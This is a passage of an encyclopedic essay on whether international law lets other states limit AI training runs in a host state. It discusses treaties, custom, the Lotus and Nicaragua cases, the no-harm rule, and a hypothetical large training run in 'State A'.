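# International jurisdiction over AI compute located within a single state's borders

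## What governing compute inside another country means

In AI policy, "compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they perform. International jurisdiction over compute concerns whether international law allows outsiders to limit what a government permits at a data centre in its territory, regulate the company operating there, or send people in to inspect the machines or switch them off. If that government has signed a treaty on the matter, the treaty mostly settles these questions, which are harder to answer when it has not.

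Some proposals for controlling advanced AI do not work without the cooperation of the government where the compute is located. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt training above a certain scale. They argue that the halt has to cover every country, because otherwise the next developer would carry on. They expect most states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, and they reserve sanctions and outright disruption for the rest. Meanwhile, many governments want data centres at home because they think relying on foreign ones undermines their sovereignty. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), which reviews 775 data centres outside the United States and the claims governments can make through the centres' operators, gives India's data centre policy and the European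 Commission's AI plan as examples.

### What a training run is and where it happens

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Computers run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). After training, the developer deploys the model, which means running copies of it for users. Foreign lawyers can then point to customers and markets as grounds for jurisdiction, but during training nothing may have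 left the building.

A large run needs thousands of chips working together and constantly exchanging results. Long distances between them slow the exchange and leave expensive hardware idle, which is why, as Sastry and colleagues note, developers usually keep a cluster together in a large data centre. Their definition still allows a cluster to have parts in different places, and "the host state" would be a much less useful idea for a run spread over four countries.

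AI training sites need so much electricity that they depend on their host government for permits and a grid connection, and that government can stop them by ordinary administrative means. *AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes warehouses of chips that draw as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that the time a project takes to get power matters more to a country's returns than energy prices or tax incentives. Training sites are also hard to hide, though it is uncertain how hard. Epoch uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so its tracking does not cover more than half.

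The United States has received 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, but many are slower models, so its share of computing power is lower. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on installed clusters instead of deliveries, put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15% as of May 2025, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France.

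The figures for China are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute). Its central estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

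Most countries have little or no AI compute. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) found that, in October 2023, customers of six large cloud providers could rent AI chips in only 30 countries. That count is old and leaves out private clusters, but it fits the later figures. A legal theory that could reach only small states without powerful allies would therefore leave out about four-fifths of the compute.

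A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who is using it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get roughly a fifth of their compute by remote access to data centres elsewhere. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the state where a firm has its headquarters from the state where the activity takes place. The two can differ widely. Swiss-headquartered companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. They add that neither link by itself establishes government control. "Host state" here means the state on whose territory the data centre stands, whoever owns or rents it.

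### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a paper by European and Chinese lawyers, divides it into making rules and enforcing them, and places the work of courts partly under each. For data centres, the older division into making rules, judging cases and enforcing the law is more useful, because a court can rule on a data centre abroad even if its officers cannot enter the building.

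Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct. A host state uses it when its parliament requires a licence for any training run above a given size. Other states use it when they make rules that affect data centres in the host state. According to ChinaTalk, an American rule of 16 November 2026 requires suppliers to have a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

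Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to decide cases. If an operator trains without the licence and the regulator sues, the host state's court adjudicates. A court in another country would also be adjudicating if it heard a claim against the operator's foreign parent company.

Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance on site. For example, officers might enter a data center to copy its logs, cut its power or seize its chips.

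International law gives states more freedom to make laws about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, upheld Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas. The Court found no general ban on states applying their laws and courts to conduct abroad, but it held that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another ...". Van Benthem and colleagues think the ban on acting in another state's territory still stands, but that states now have less freedom to legislate about conduct abroad. States justify such laws by pointing to a link with the conduct, such as the person's nationality or a threat to their own vital interests, and other states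 protest when they find the claim excessive. Even when the link justifies the law, a state ordinarily needs the host's consent to enforce it on foreign soil.

Malaysia shows how these powers can be split between states. The November rule requires an American licence for advanced chip shipments to Malaysia and several other countries. The power to open a crate inside Malaysia belongs to Malaysian customs officers, who lack the customer list. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state with territorial power over the hardware is better placed to impose its rules than one legislating from abroad. That seems right but incomplete, since Malaysia had territorial power and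 still had to ask Washington for the buyers' names.

### Three questions, and where the law comes from

Someone who claims that international law cannot touch a domestic data centre might mean any of three things.

- International law does not bind the host state, so its government may permit whatever training it likes.
- No other state may regulate the company, for instance by restricting the chips it can buy.
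- Nobody may act on the host's soil, whether with inspectors, malware or missiles.

These claims can be true or false independently of one another. The United States did not need to accuse Malaysia of breaking any law before it wrote its chip rule. A host state can invite inspectors in even if it has no duty to anyone. If a host breaches its duties, injured states may demand that it stop, and perhaps retaliate, but the breach does not give them a right to send inspectors in.

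International law binds the host state only if a rule applies to it, usually one from a treaty or from custom.

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, and it binds those that have consented to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party (a state that has not joined) without that state's consent. If a hundred governments ratified a cap on AI training, a government that stayed out would have no obligations under it. Treaties can still affect that government. The members might agree not to sell it chips, which would put pressure on it without binding it. It has probably also joined older, broader treaties, most importantly the United Nations Charter, whose general terms apply to data centres even though they were written before data centres existed.

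A rule of customary international law exists when states generally follow a practice and do so because they regard it as law, an attitude lawyers call *opinio juris*. The rule needs no signature and binds even states that had no part in making it, except those that objected openly and persistently while it was forming. Custom specifically about AI training can hardly exist yet, since the large runs are only a few years old and a handful of countries host nearly all of them. That may not matter much, because Van Benthem and colleagues take the customary rules on jurisdiction to apply to digital technology automatically, without proof of practice specific to it. If the same goes for other general customs, such as a state's duty to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to its neighbours, then the argument is about whether training falls under an existing rule, which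 removes the need to prove a new one. Their paper does not extend the point to AI training, and a government in the middle of a large run would presumably contest it.

### State A's training run

The legal tests can be compared by applying them to a hypothetical case. State A belongs to the United Nations, as nearly every country does, but has joined no AI treaty. A local company is training a model in one data centre, on 100,000 chips that a firm in State B designed. The company has not released the model. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips alone would cost around $3 billion.

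Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second and the cluster achieves 40% utilisation, meaning that 40% of this peak goes into useful work and the rest is lost to waiting and overhead. In the notation below, 1e24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cluster | 100,000 chips × 9.9e14 operations a second × 0.40 | 3.96e19 FLOP a second, or about 4e19 |
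| Total after 90 days | 3.96e19 × 7,776,000 seconds | 3.08e26 FLOP, or about 3e26 |
| Time to reach 1e24 FLOP | 1e24 ÷ 3.96e19 | about 25,250 seconds, or seven hours |

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above a cap of 1e24. State A's run ends at about 300 times that cap, and is more than 70 times larger than their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of 2025. The chip speed and utilisation are assumptions, but the conclusion depends little on them. The run would pass the cap in fourteen hours at half the assumed speed, and in three and a half hours at double.

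Most governments need more than seven hours to agree on a statement. A legal response that begins when the run crosses the cap is too late to keep it under the cap, though it might still stop the run during the remaining twelve weeks. Outsiders could act more usefully in the earlier months, while the company is buying chips and constructing the building, but they would then be objecting to a building before any run had started.

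The case is deliberately hard. State A has joined no AI treaty, so no one can argue that it agreed to a cap. The company is local, so no other state can claim jurisdiction over it as a national. The model is unreleased, so it has no foreign customers or victims. Only the chips connect the case to another country. Real cases will usually be easier because they have more foreign connections, such as a foreign owner or a tenant logging in from abroad. But this case is easier than reality in one respect, because State A is neither the United States nor China.

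There are six main views of what international law permits here.

1. The host state decides, because training at home falls within its domestic jurisdiction (the matters that international law leaves each state free to settle for itself) and State A has agreed to no limit.
2. Risk to other states limits the host state, which must take reasonable measures to keep activities on its territory from doing them significant harm.
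3. Some domestic conduct concerns everyone, as genocide does even when it never crosses a border, and sufficiently reckless training might come to belong in that class.
4. The UN Security Council can bind the host state, with or without an AI treaty, if it finds a threat to the peace and uses its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter.
5. Other states can govern through chips, companies and markets, leaving State A's territory alone and regulating what passes through their own hands, starting with State B's chips.
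6. Force is lawful as a last resort, so that if the danger is grave enough and everything else has failed, other states may disable or destroy the data centre.

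## The view that the host state decides

The simplest answer to State A's critics is that State A never agreed to a limit. Lawyers who take this view accept that international law could cap training runs, but only with the host state's consent. Until the host consents, they think the decision belongs to its own parliament and regulators.

There is a good case for requiring the host state's consent, apart from any legal text. Nobody is very confident about which training runs are dangerous, so if outsiders could impose a limit, the strongest of them would probably set it, on the advice of their own experts. Most countries have little compute, and many are trying to get more. If the United States and China could write a cap and apply it to everyone, these countries would be giving up something the two leaders already have. A consent requirement lets them ask for something in return, such as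 access to models or help with safety testing. It also makes a cap easier to run, because a host that has agreed can open its permits, electricity records and buildings to inspectors.

If the host state decides, a single refusal may defeat the whole scheme. This is why Scher and colleagues want their halt to cover every country.

### *Lotus* and the burden of finding a rule

The usual legal starting point is the *Lotus* case, although it is an odd precedent for a host state because it arose from a collision on the high seas. A French ship struck a Turkish one, killing eight Turks. When the French ship reached Constantinople, the police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a basis in international law to try a Frenchman for what he did aboard a French ship. Turkey answered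 that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case in Turkey's favor.

The Court reasoned that states are bound only by rules they have freely accepted, through treaties or through usages generally accepted as law. It concluded that "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Anyone who objects to State A's run must therefore identify a rule that prohibits it.

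The judgment supports State A less than that suggests. Turkey won the right to apply its law to a foreigner's act outside Turkey, partly because the effects fell on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. If State B passes a law on training runs abroad, it can rely on the same presumption and argue that State A must identify a rule forbidding that law. Judge Loder's dissenting view would have protected State A better. He thought that because states are independent, a state's criminal law cannot extend to what a foreigner does on foreign territory.

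Even if no rule prohibits the training run, State A may not have a right to carry it out. Bruno Simma, a judge of the International Court of Justice, criticised the *Lotus* approach in a 2010 declaration attached to the Court's opinion on Kosovo's independence. He objected to treating everything that international law does not prohibit as permitted, since the law may simply take no position. If he is right, State A could finish the run without breaching international law, but it could not claim a right to train that other states must respect. It would therefore have a weaker basis for complaining if foreign governments refused to trade with it.

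### The Charter and the rules on treaties

Under Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through Security Council enforcement measures under Chapter VII. This protects State A only from the UN, so State A would rely on the customary rule of non-intervention against State B. That rule forbids states to coerce one another over matters each may decide freely.

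The United Nations has discussed domestic matters despite Article 2(7). In 1946 the General Assembly took up South Africa's treatment of its Indian population over South Africa's objection that this was an internal affair. The Assembly could likewise debate State A's run and recommend that it stop, but the recommendation would not be binding.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. Articles 35 to 38 set out how, if State A did not join the treaty, a cap could still affect it.

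- Under Article 35, the members can offer State A an obligation, which arises only if State A expressly accepts it in writing.
- Under Article 36, the members can also offer a right, such as the use of shared safety tools. Here the law presumes State A's assent unless State A indicates otherwise, but State A has to meet any conditions attached to using the right.
- Under Article 37, once State A has accepted an obligation, changing or revoking it takes the consent of both sides, unless they agreed otherwise.
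- Under Article 38, nothing in the earlier articles prevents a rule in the treaty from binding State A as customary law.

Article 36 gives states that have agreed to a cap some leverage over State A, which might accept limits to get the tools. Article 38 is the main weakness in State A's defence.

### Nicaragua's armaments and State A's chips

The best modern authority for the host-state view is Nicaragua's case against the United States. Nicaragua sued over US support for the contras, who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and over attacks that included the mining of several ports in early 1984. One US complaint was that Nicaragua had built up far more military strength than it needed. The International Court of Justice (1986) called this irrelevant. It found no rules, other than those the state concerned had accepted "by treaty or otherwise", under which "the level of armaments of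 a sovereign State can be limited", and said that this principle held for all states without exception.

This holding is easily extended to compute. If a government may buy as many missiles as it likes until it agrees otherwise, it can surely buy chips, which mostly run commercial software. But the holding has some weaknesses as a precedent. The United States had withdrawn by this stage and, as the International Court of Justice noted, filed no pleading on the merits, so nobody argued the other side. The Court was also deciding whether Nicaragua's arms could help justify what the United States had done to it, not whether Nicaragua owed its neighbours any care in handling those arms.

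The larger difficulty is that the holding in *Nicaragua* concerns how much a state possesses. The analogy to State A's 100,000 chips is close, but a training run is an activity. A state free to own any number of missiles can still break the law by testing one over its neighbour's territory. The Court placed domestic policy within a state's exclusive jurisdiction only "provided of course that it does not violate any obligation of international law". *Nicaragua* is therefore strong authority against a claim that State A has too much compute, but much weaker authority against a claim that this particular run endangers other countries.

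The judgment also addresses what counts as consent. In 1979 Nicaragua's new leaders told the Organization of American States that they planned free elections, and the United States Congress later accused them of breaking that commitment. The Court held that the statement was a political pledge with no legal force. Even if it had been binding, it would have been owed to the Organization, and the United States could not have insisted on it alone. By the same reasoning, a summit declaration about developing AI responsibly, signed by State A's ministers, would probably be only a political pledge. The Court saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself on matters as domestic as elections, so State A could in principle agree to a treaty on AI training.

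### Domestic jurisdiction changes over time

In November 1921 France and the authorities in its protectorates of Tunis and Morocco issued decrees that made certain people born there French. Some of them were British subjects, and Britain protested. France replied that nationality was its own affair. It relied on a forerunner of Article 2(7), a clause in the Covenant of the League of Nations that kept the League's Council from making recommendations on matters solely within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Council asked the Permanent Court whether France was right.

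The Court's 1923 opinion is the main problem for the host-state view on its own terms. According to Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, a summary of the case with later commentary, the Court called the scope of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question; it depends upon the development of international relations". It accepted that nationality was still a domestic matter in principle. But Britain had relied on older treaties with Tunis and Morocco, and only international law could settle whether those treaties were still in force, so the dispute was not solely a domestic matter for France. The Court did not decide whether the decrees were lawful.

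The reasoning gives State A some support. The Court recognised that a matter may closely concern several states and still be one that international law leaves to one of them. To make the run an international matter, State B must therefore point to a legal ground, not just show that it has a lot at stake. Merely citing a treaty is not enough, but the ground need only appear, on a provisional view, to be legally relevant to the dispute. If State B meets that test, State A can no longer refuse to discuss the run on the basis that it is a domestic matter, though State A may still win the argument.

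Nationality has since become much less domestic. In commentary collected by Melbourne Law School, Laura van Waas thinks the law has "moved a long way" and now includes duties to prevent statelessness and avoid discrimination. William Worster finds that governments may still strip people of nationality, but not arbitrarily, and that they need a good reason to leave someone stateless. This change took decades, and much of it came through treaties that states chose to join. AI training could well be a domestic matter in 2026 and no longer be one by 2046.

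### How a cap could bind a state that never joined

Article 38 does not rule out a treaty cap becoming customary law. The standard guide is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written by the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the General Assembly. A treaty rule can match custom because it records an existing custom, because it completed one that was forming, or because states later came to follow it generally and regard it as law. There is hardly any custom on AI training to record, so a cap would probably have to start the practice itself.

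1. The treaty has to contain a rule suited to being general law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice refused to apply a treaty's method for dividing the seabed to West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. One reason was that the treaty let its own members opt out of the method. A cap with a broad exception for national security might fail in the same way.
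2. States outside the treaty have to follow the cap. Compliance by members proves little, because the treaty already obliges them to comply. Richard Baxter, an American international lawyer, noticed the awkward result in 1970: the more states join a treaty, the fewer remain outside whose conduct could show a custom.
3. Those outsiders have to follow it because they think the law requires them to. Most countries have never had the chips for a very large run, so their restraint shows nothing about their legal views. The Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with a similar point in *Lotus*. France argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions, and the Court replied that this would show a custom only if they had held back out of a sense of duty.
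4. The practice has to become widespread, representative and consistent. No minimum period applies, but the 1969 judgment requires a practice that forms quickly to be extensive and virtually uniform, and to include the states whose interests are specially affected.

A cap's precise number would make it harder, though perhaps not impossible, for the cap to become customary international law. Custom can include a specific number, such as the twelve-mile limit of the territorial sea. A threshold that a technical committee lowers every year as training methods improve would be more difficult to establish as custom.

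Specially affected states are those most involved in an activity or most likely to feel the effects of a rule about it. Some lawyers distrust the idea because it can seem to give powerful states more say. According to the United Nations record of the Commission's debate, one member said that after hearing Mr. Tladi he still did not find the concept particularly problematic. The Commission kept the concept in the commentary but warned that the term does not refer to a state's power.

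The United States and China are both specially affected on any reading of the term. A custom against large training runs is unlikely to form while either country continues them and insists that they are lawful. Other states may also qualify. For rules on foreign investment, the United Nations commentary counts the countries that receive capital as well as those that send it. By the same logic, countries without data centres could claim to be specially affected if a dangerous model would harm them too. Their support would strengthen a proposed custom, but it would not make up for opposition from the main hosts.

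In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, for example, the International Court of Justice found that a growing belief in a ban on their use had not become custom because some states still held firmly to deterrence. When 122 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law.

A smaller host has the weaker defence of becoming a persistent objector to a customary rule. It is exempt only while it keeps objecting, and it must make its objection clear to other states. In 1951 the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, which had always resisted it. This defence does not work against a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart.

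Objecting takes little more than some letters and speeches, but State A must start before a cap becomes customary law. If it says nothing for the ten years in which the custom forms, and objects only after building a data centre, it is too late. Silence counts as acceptance only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government with no AI industry could argue that its circumstances had not called for one.

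Customary law could therefore plausibly bind a middle-power host state that has not objected, provided the United States and China both support the cap. It would be nearly useless against either of those two. Custom also forms far too slowly to address a ninety-day run, so the rule would have to be in place before the run began.

### Whether territory is the right test for digital activity

Some scholars reject this view's starting point, arguing that territorial sovereignty is a poor fit for anything online. Krishnamurthy, in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, observes that people experience the internet as a place of its own, and worries that full sovereignty allows governments to break it up into national networks. He would borrow from the law of the sea, under which a coastal state's powers weaken with distance from the shore and other states keep rights, such as passage, in the same waters.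 States could similarly have layered and limited powers over cyberspace.

Svantesson, Haataja and colleagues (2023), in *On Sovereignty*, also think that territorial thinking is poorly suited to the internet. They report general agreement that sovereignty applies online, but very little progress in working out how. They propose basing sovereignty on the dignity of the state instead, though they admit this may make a vague concept vaguer.

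The reply for State A starts from a point Krishnamurthy concedes, that on the prevailing view of current law, sovereignty over cyberspace is territorial because its infrastructure is physical. He is proposing to change that law. His proposal also applies less well to training than to most digital activity. State A's training run has no users and almost no foreign traffic, and it takes place in one building that depends on the local grid. If the law of the sea is the model, the building is comparable to a state's land territory rather than to the sea.

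The criticism is stronger when a foreign tenant rents the chips or a developer splits one run between several countries, because a machine's location is then a weaker reason to give its host state control. Lawyers also disagree about whether foreign agents who enter a computer remotely are acting on the host state's territory. None of this gives other states a veto over an ordinary run at a single site.

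### What governments have agreed so far

The host-state view would lose much of its practical importance if most governments had accepted limits on training. They have not.

Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first binding agreement with a global focus. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention to countries outside Europe. Its 36 articles cover matters such as human dignity, privacy, transparency and remedies, but Figueroa finds no new mechanism in them for managing AI's risks. Article 3, the most relevant to training, excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also lets members exempt activities that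 protect their national security. If State A joined, the convention would probably still not cover its unreleased model.

The United Nations has produced advice and meetings on AI. All 193 members of UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and a yearly forum to discuss AI governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could still matter indirectly, because a government that had read its warnings would find it harder to say later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

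In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The talks matter beyond their legal content because the practice of these two governments would count most towards customary international law. But neither the dialogue nor the channel obliges either government to train less.

Figueroa objects more broadly to relying on states at all, because treaties put the burden of compliance on governments, while a few companies hold much of the power and sometimes have more resources than the countries they operate in. This is a fair criticism of rules about how companies use AI, especially in poorer countries. It applies less to large training sites, because even a weak government usually decides who gets a building permit and a grid connection, though it might not dare to refuse a big investor.

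Official American statements are close to the host-state view. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States nevertheless adopted its chip rule of November 2026, which restricts what data centres abroad can buy. The rule is consistent with the principle that nobody else may regulate American compute, but it is harder to reconcile with the principle that every host decides for itself. Washington can answer that it is regulating exports of its own goods.

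China has expressed more support for international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports creating an AI governance body within the UN framework, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In the same initiative, China insists on national sovereignty and on every country's equal right to develop AI. Such an institution could share technology and write standards while leaving each host state in charge of its own training runs. In these statements, neither government has accepted that an outside body could stop a run on its territory. Such statements do not yet amount to persistent objection, because no customary cap is emerging to object to, but they are good evidence that no such custom exists.

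### State A under this view

State A has joined no AI treaty and accepted no cap in writing, and no customary cap exists. Under *Lotus*, State A's critics must show that a rule forbids the run, and under *Nicaragua* they have no legal complaint about the number of chips it owns. On the host-state view, its government may let the run finish or order the company to stop, whatever cap other states have agreed among themselves. Other states may criticise the decision and offer money, technology or a treaty to change it.

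On this view, the answer changes if State A has accepted a relevant obligation, even in an older treaty that its drafters never meant for computers, or if an existing general custom covers the run. International law has no special rule about most factories, but a factory that poisons a river can still put its government in breach of a duty to the country downstream. If State B says that the run creates a serious risk of harm outside State A, it is relying on a general duty. *Nationality Decrees* suggests that State A then has to answer the claim, not just point out that the data centre is on its own land.

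## The view that risk to other states limits the host state

State B would rely on the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule is part of customary international law, so it binds State A whatever treaties it has joined. Lawyers who take this view accept that the host state controls its own permits and inspections, but they think it must consider people abroad when it uses those powers.

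Like the host-state view, this argument starts from sovereignty. If State A has the right to decide what happens on its territory, State B has the same right over its own, and State A interferes with that right if it lets a factory poison State B's air. The rule is also useful in practice because State A's government otherwise has little reason to consider harm to people in State B, who cannot vote in State A and usually have no share in the profits.

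### How the rule developed

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) gives the fullest judicial account of the rule, which it traces to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter was travelling down a valley into the United States, where it damaged farmland and trees. The two governments took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to injure another state by fumes, if the harm is serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

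The *Trail Smelter* tribunal also limited the plant's emissions and required instruments to monitor them. An international body was regulating a single privately owned plant, as some people would like to see done with data centres, but only because Canada had agreed. State B would also fail to meet the tribunal's standard of proof, because it has no injury to show.

The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 added a duty to warn. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by returning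 without permission to sweep the channel for mines and collect evidence, which Albania's failure to warn did not justify.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties under a river treaty to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the mill stayed open. The Court also held that, even without such a treaty, general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. In 2015, in a pair of cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it said that the underlying principle applies to proposed activities generally, not just industrial ones.

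### The climate opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases. In its unanimous opinion of July 2025, the Court rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct cross-border harm, such as smoke drifting from a chimney, and not a global process with countless sources. It said a state has to do its part even if nobody can work out its exact share of the damage. By the same reasoning, State A could not excuse a dangerous run by pointing out that other countries allow them too.

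The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take the measures reasonably available to prevent harm but does not have to succeed. The Court expects states to pass laws that regulate private companies as well as public bodies, and to monitor compliance and enforce those laws. States must also actively look for the scientific information they need to judge a risk. The required care increases with the likelihood and seriousness of the possible harm and with the state's resources. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent".

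The opinion treats precaution, the principle that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing grave harm, as part of due diligence. The Court adopted a test from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, under which a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This is probably the most useful passage for State B, which can offer expert warnings but no proof. The Court said that precaution guides the level of care a state must take, and the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Court cited, calls only for cost-effective measures. A warning about an activity therefore does not necessarily oblige State A to ban it.

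The Court's earlier judgments left unclear whether a state could breach the main duty before any harm occurred. In *Pulp Mills*, it found that Uruguay had skipped procedural steps but had not breached its duties on pollution. Jutta Brunnée, the dean of law at the University of Toronto, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a breach never required harm and that the Court has now said so clearly. A state that fails to take appropriate action may be acting unlawfully whether or not harm follows, and the complaining state has to prove harm only if it wants compensation. State B needs this because it wants State A to act before the company releases the model.

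### States outside the treaties

Advisory opinions are not binding, but they often clarify binding law. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the example of the United States, which remains subject to the customary rules on climate change even after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

The climate treaties still affect what those rules require. The Court said that full, good-faith compliance with the treaties suggests substantial compliance with custom as well. A non-party that cooperates to an equivalent degree may also be meeting its customary duties, but one that does not has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies are lawful. Foster wonders whether the Court was signalling a reversal of the usual burden of proof, which requires the complaining state to prove its case. That would be a notable change from *Pulp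 Mills*, where the Court refused to let precaution reverse the burden.

If many countries adopted an AI treaty, its members could use this reasoning against State A. Under the no-harm rule, a cap in the treaty would only need to be good evidence of what careful governments do, not a rule of customary law itself. State A could exceed the cap and still argue that its own safeguards were just as good, but it might have to prove this. According to the Court, non-binding technical standards can also be evidence of reasonable care, so states could start making this argument before any treaty exists.

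But the Court was describing treaties that nearly every country has joined, and it relied on the general practice of states in carrying them out. No comparable treaty or practice exists for AI training. A cap agreed among twenty governments would be weak evidence of what other states regard as reasonable care.

### The 2001 articles as a test

The International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm from hazardous activities (2001) set out the duty of prevention in detail. They apply if four conditions are met.

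1. International law does not prohibit the activity. State A's best argument under the host-state view, that no rule forbids its run, therefore satisfies this condition and does not end the dispute. State B can use the articles now and still argue later that the run is illegal.
2. The activity involves a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment.
3. The harm would come about through the activity's physical consequences.
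4. The harm would fall in another state's territory, or somewhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The two states need not share a border.

The state responsible for prevention is normally the one where the activity takes place. The Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so State A could not pass its duties to State B just because a firm from State B designed the chips, or to the home state of a foreign tenant. If a developer split a computing run between several countries, each would have its own duties.

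Article 2 defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission considered the likelihood and severity of an accident together. Suppose one activity has a 50% chance of killing 20 people abroad, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives ten expected deaths in each case. The Commission did not adopt this formula or any numerical threshold, but it clearly meant to cover some activities that will almost certainly cause no harm. It left out activities with a very low probability of harm that would be significant but not disastrous.

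"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial", and it must be measurable by objective standards. The risk is also objective, in that it depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time. State A therefore cannot rely on its company's ignorance, and State B cannot use hindsight to prove that a risk was foreseeable. This test works well for a dam or a chemical plant but less well for a large training run, because properly informed observers disagree about the danger and the definition gives a judge no basis for choosing between their views.

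An activity can also become risky after it has started. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and notes that new scientific knowledge can have the same effect. A training run that looked ordinary at first might therefore come under the articles later, if tests of the partly trained model revealed unexpected abilities.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur for them, records in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them, a fairly cool reception. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, an official summary last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They therefore bind State A only where they match customary international law. The Court's 2025 opinion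 supports the main duties to prevent harm, assess risks and, where necessary, notify and consult other states. Details such as deadlines are much less certain to have become law.

### The duties that follow

If an activity meets the four conditions, the host state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. The articles also set out a procedure.

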